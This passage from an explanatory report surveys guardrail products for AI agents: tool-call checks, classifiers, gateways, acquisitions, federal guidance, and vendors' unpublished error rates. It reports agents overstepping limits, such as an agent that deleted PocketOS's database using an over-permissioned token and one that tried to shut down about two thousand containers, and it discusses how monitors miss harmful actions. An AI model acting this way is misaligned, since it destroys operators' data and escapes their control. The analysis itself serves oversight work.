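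Cloud platforms run similar checks inside their own services. Microsoft Foundry, which companies use to build and run agents, applies guardrails when an agent calls a tool and again when the result comes back. Microsoft's Agent 365 sends calls to registered tools through its own gateway. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Guardian Agents, which Microsoft introduced in October 2026 to monitor other agents and restrict their access when they stray from their jobs. Red Hat's OpenShift AI is a possible alternative, and Ableidinger divides its protections into containment, identity and governance. The shop has less to install on these platforms but also less chance to inspect how the checks work.

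Controls built into an agent, such as auto mode and Auto-review, need little setup. They can also use information that an outside product may not receive, such as the user's original request. Anthropic lets organisations add their own rules about what auto mode must never allow, and administrators can turn the mode off for everyone. The shop would still need separate controls for agents from other companies.

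Security companies sell broader products that combine several of these functions. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, describes how Zenity's software works:

1. It finds the agents on a company's network and records which tools and data each one can use.
2. It flags excessive permissions, such as an agent that can change a database it only needs to read.
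3. An administrator describes forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules.
4. The software checks each action against the rules. Depending on how serious a violation is, it blocks the action or shuts down the agent.
5. It logs the steps that led to the violation, along with the application and user session that started the agent.

The third step is convenient but risky. If the administrator writes "don't refund expensive items", the assistant has to choose a price limit, and the administrator needs to check it.

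Responsibility for a failure depends partly on who was supposed to do what:

| Product | The shop's job | The supplier's job |
|---|---|---|
| Open toolkit | Write the rules, run the software and update it | Usually nothing it has promised to do |
| Gateway that the shop runs | Write the rules and route calls through the gateway | Fix faults, if the shop pays for support |
| Cloud platform | Register the tools and choose the policies | Run the checks as described |
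| Built-in control | Choose the mode and state the limits of each task | Maintain the classifier and its standard rules |

A customer who loses money will complain to the shop, whichever product failed. Air Canada had to honour a policy its chatbot invented, and the shop could expect to be held responsible in a similar way. Its contract with the supplier would determine whether it could then recover the money. A customer who ignored Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have a weaker complaint.

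### From free toolkits to large purchases

The first widely used toolkits, such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard, were free and came out in 2023. Harvey (2026), a company that sells AI agents to law firms, says developers download Guardrails AI's toolkit more than 250,000 times a month.

Downloads far outnumber users, because automated systems often download the same software each time they build or test a program. A company that did this 100 times a day would account for about 3,000 downloads a month, and 84 such companies could produce the entire total. Figures for individual customers are smaller but easier to interpret. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

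Larger companies have since bought many of the start-ups. SecurityWeek counted 13 security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024. These were only 3% of the 426 deals it tracked that year, and some may not have involved agents. By November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Check Point now sells one of these, a filter for planted instructions called Lakera Guard, under its own name.

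Many of the companies that bought makers of guardrail tools already sold security software. Snyk bought Invariant Labs, which had built a guardrail layer for models and agents, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025). In February 2026, Proofpoint bought Acuvity to give its customers more control over agents, according to CRN's *Proofpoint Expands AI Security Offerings With Acuvity Acquisition*. Anaconda, which supplies programming tools to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 for its security and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*.

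Companies that sell agents have been buying too. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in AI systems before release, and planned to build it into Frontier, its platform for running agents at work (OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). In September, Harvey bought Guardrails AI, along with a simulator that tests agents on artificial users. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counts 37 security deals in October and names the model developers Anthropic and Cohere among the companies behind the significant ones.

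These purchases matter to people who use the free versions. OpenAI promised to keep improving Promptfoo's open-source project. Harvey said the Guardrails AI team would start work immediately on Harvey's own projects, but made no promise about the toolkit. The shop could keep using the code, but it might have to fix any new faults itself.

The known acquisition prices are high. CrowdStrike agreed in November to pay a reported $495 million for two start-ups, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). F5, a network and security company, announced in December that it would pay about $700 million for Zenity, $200 million more than Zenity's last valuation. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue this financial year. The deal may not close until April, so that figure probably covers only part of a year. Even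 if a full year brought in twice as much, F5 would be paying more than 17 times Zenity's annual revenue.

Investors presumably expect rapid growth, but they may be wrong, and the price is not evidence that the product stops many harmful actions. F5 predicts that the $700 million purchase will increase its revenue in the long term, though it has an interest in saying so. It has cut its earnings forecast for the year by 4.1%.

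New companies are still entering the market. AIR Security appeared in September with $50 million in funding and a "firewall" that checks the add-ons agents use for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). A month later, Wheatley (2026) covered another start-up in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*.

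Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, doubts that all these products will survive separately. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he compared the market to early fraud detection, when banks bought one tool to recognise devices and another to apply rules. Buyers eventually wanted a single system that combined the signals and decided whether to allow each payment. Care expects the lasting product for agents to decide at runtime what an agent may do, taking into account whom it is acting for. He thinks separate detectors for prompt injection are "on borrowed time" because gateways and model developers will include their own.

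His prediction about detectors is plausible, because the Claude models in Trajectory Labs' test left almost nothing for a separate filter to catch. Care's preferred product would also be more useful to the shop, where the most likely problem is a refund that involves no attacker.

### Where the demand comes from

Incidents are the most obvious source of demand, but companies draw different lessons from them. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents involved the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that programs depend on. He approves of where Nvidia's new agent safety platform enforces its limits but says it must also check what it lets through. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells software for checking outside code. His argument fits some of the attacks, but the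 agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only an access token with too many permissions.

Customers also ask for controls before they buy. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, says that before letting an agent handle client work, every law firm asks, "how do you know what it will do?" A supplier that can't answer may lose the sale even if none of its agents has ever caused harm. This gives suppliers a reason to buy a guardrail early, but also to prefer one that is easy to describe in a questionnaire over one that works well.

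Laws that don't mention agents still create some demand for guardrail tools, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will want fewer of them. Insurers could add to this demand. Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants whether staff need multi-factor authentication to log in, and an insurer covering an agent's mistakes would have a similar reason to ask about spending limits and backups.

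Technical standards may influence all of these decisions. In February 2026, NIST launched a programme to develop standards and guidance for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists its main subjects as security, identity and getting different systems to work together. The law firm Pillsbury expects the work could affect what companies require of suppliers and what regulators expect in industries they supervise. Even voluntary standards can have this effect, because the shop would have to answer if its bank asked whether its agent met one.

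### What the federal measures cover

NIST's programme concerns agents in general, so its results could apply directly to the shop. Two other measures from the autumn of 2026 have narrower audiences, though their subject matter overlaps with guardrails:

| Measure | Main audience | Does it cover the shop's guardrails? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent standards programme, February | Companies that build or use agents | It could, once there are standards to follow |
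| White House accord, September | Six companies that signed it | No, except through the models the shop uses |
| Ten practices from three federal agencies, October | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Probably not, though it has useful advice |

The October practices come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations whose agents do long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. They are probably not meant for an agent that processes an $80 refund in five steps.

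The agencies define an incident as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but a successful prompt injection would not, because an attacker directed it. A company that followed only this guidance could therefore neglect a large part of the problem. Some of the practices would still help the shop, such as checking that its monitors work, keeping evidence, and strengthening containment before restarting an agent that has gone wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the guidance as the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for model tests, but the shop is unlikely to run such tests.

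The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, applies to companies at the frontier. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
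2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board committee is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same day.

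The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It could still improve the guardrails that signatories build into their own agents, such as auto mode, because it covers models after release as well as in training. It doesn't cover a gateway or filter that a customer buys elsewhere. Microsoft, which makes the Agent Governance Toolkit, Foundry and Agent 365, is not one of the six signatories.

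### Fear and missing error rates

One criticism of the industry is that vendors use alarming incidents to sell products without publishing how often those products fail. When F5 announced its purchase of Zenity, its chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, said that together the companies could "stop the wrong actions without slowing the right ones". To judge that claim, a buyer would need to know how often the products miss wrong actions and how often they slow right ones.

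Directories don't necessarily show whether a guardrail tool works. Agent Security Index checks each listing against the vendor's own website, which can catch a wrong description but doesn't test the filter itself. Its entry for Lakera Guard marks the laboratory test as pending.

Vendors can reply that a single error rate would mislead buyers. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed a far larger share of actions on ambiguous requests than in the company's own test. A vendor with customers in both banking and retail would also struggle to choose one representative figure. Vendors may also want to keep their test cases secret from attackers. These concerns are reasonable, but vendors could still publish several figures with a description of each test, and let an outsider run some of the tests privately.

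Another reply is that much of what vendors sell isn't a classifier. If Zenity's software reports that an agent has permission to change a database it only reads, the customer can check this and remove the permission. Finding one such agent might be worth the price, and the customer couldn't learn beforehand from a published error rate whether it had one. However, a list of each agent's assigned permissions could easily have missed the token at PocketOS, because the token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task.

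A buyer can measure the error rates itself. The shop could run a new product for two weeks in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. If staff found that it would have blocked 100 of 5,000 legitimate calls, the false-positive rate would be 2%. To estimate the false-negative rate, the shop would have to stage bad refunds, since real ones are rare. If the product missed 6 of 60, the measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate for refunds like these could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. The trial would be rough and take some effort, but the shop would learn more from it than from a list of incidents at other companies.

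Counting blocked actions is a poor substitute, though vendors like to do it. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one refusal by auto mode, and calls this evidence that the feature is "doing real work". But auto mode's false-positive rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's March test. If a typical session at Gusto had 26 harmless calls that reached the classifier, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

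1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁶ ≈ 10%

False alarms alone could therefore account for the whole figure. Auto mode has stopped some dangerous actions, including an attempt by an agent at Anthropic to shut down about two thousand running containers, but the number of refusals doesn't show how often it does so.

### A free check from the company that sells the agent

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computation that auto mode's classifier uses. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month. The change removes a reason to switch the classifier off. Together with the new default, it also protects people who would never have looked for a guardrail to buy. 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either bypassed permission checks altogether or told the software to stop asking about a shell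 command.

The objection is that the company selling the agent now also supplies the safety check, chooses how strict it is and reports how well it works. Anthropic benefits when agents work for longer without interruption, and in announcing the change it promoted auto mode partly by citing the extra code that customers produced. It has a reason to be lenient, because a false alarm annoys the customer and slows the agent down, while most of the harm falls on the customer when the check misses a harmful deletion. Dropping the charge gives it another reason. Anthropic now earns nothing from the checks to offset their cost, so it saves money if fewer actions reach the classifier or a cheaper model does the checking.

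There is no sign that Anthropic weakened the classifier for this reason. It says it strengthened the classifier over the same period, and it published more about the classifier's errors than most vendors do. Anthropic would lose customers after a widely reported disaster, and a developer that can see how its agents fail is well placed to write checks for them. Independent vendors have incentives too. A company that sells only guardrails does better when customers are worried, and a product that blocks a lot may look more valuable than one that rarely needs to.

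The free check also makes it harder for independent vendors to compete. In the earlier example, where the average loss was $5 per task, a classifier like auto mode's was worth up to $4.15. Suppose the company already has auto mode and is considering a second product that catches half of the 17% that auto mode misses. The second product prevents another 8.5% of the harm, so it is worth at most

$5 × 0.085 ≈ $0.43 per task

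That is about a tenth as much. Customers are right to pay less for the second product, but if this forces independent vendors to close or sell to larger companies, fewer outsiders will notice when a built-in check gets worse. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is awkward because companies can use Promptfoo to test agents, and OpenAI sells agents.

The auditors due under the White House accord could help, since both Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the five dated commitments requires it to publish the findings. A customer may therefore learn that Anthropic has an auditor without learning how many dangerous actions auto mode lets through.

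For now, the shop can use the free classifier without relying on it alone. A fixed limit at the payment service would probably add more protection than a second model would, and the shop could test it in an afternoon by trying to refund $201.
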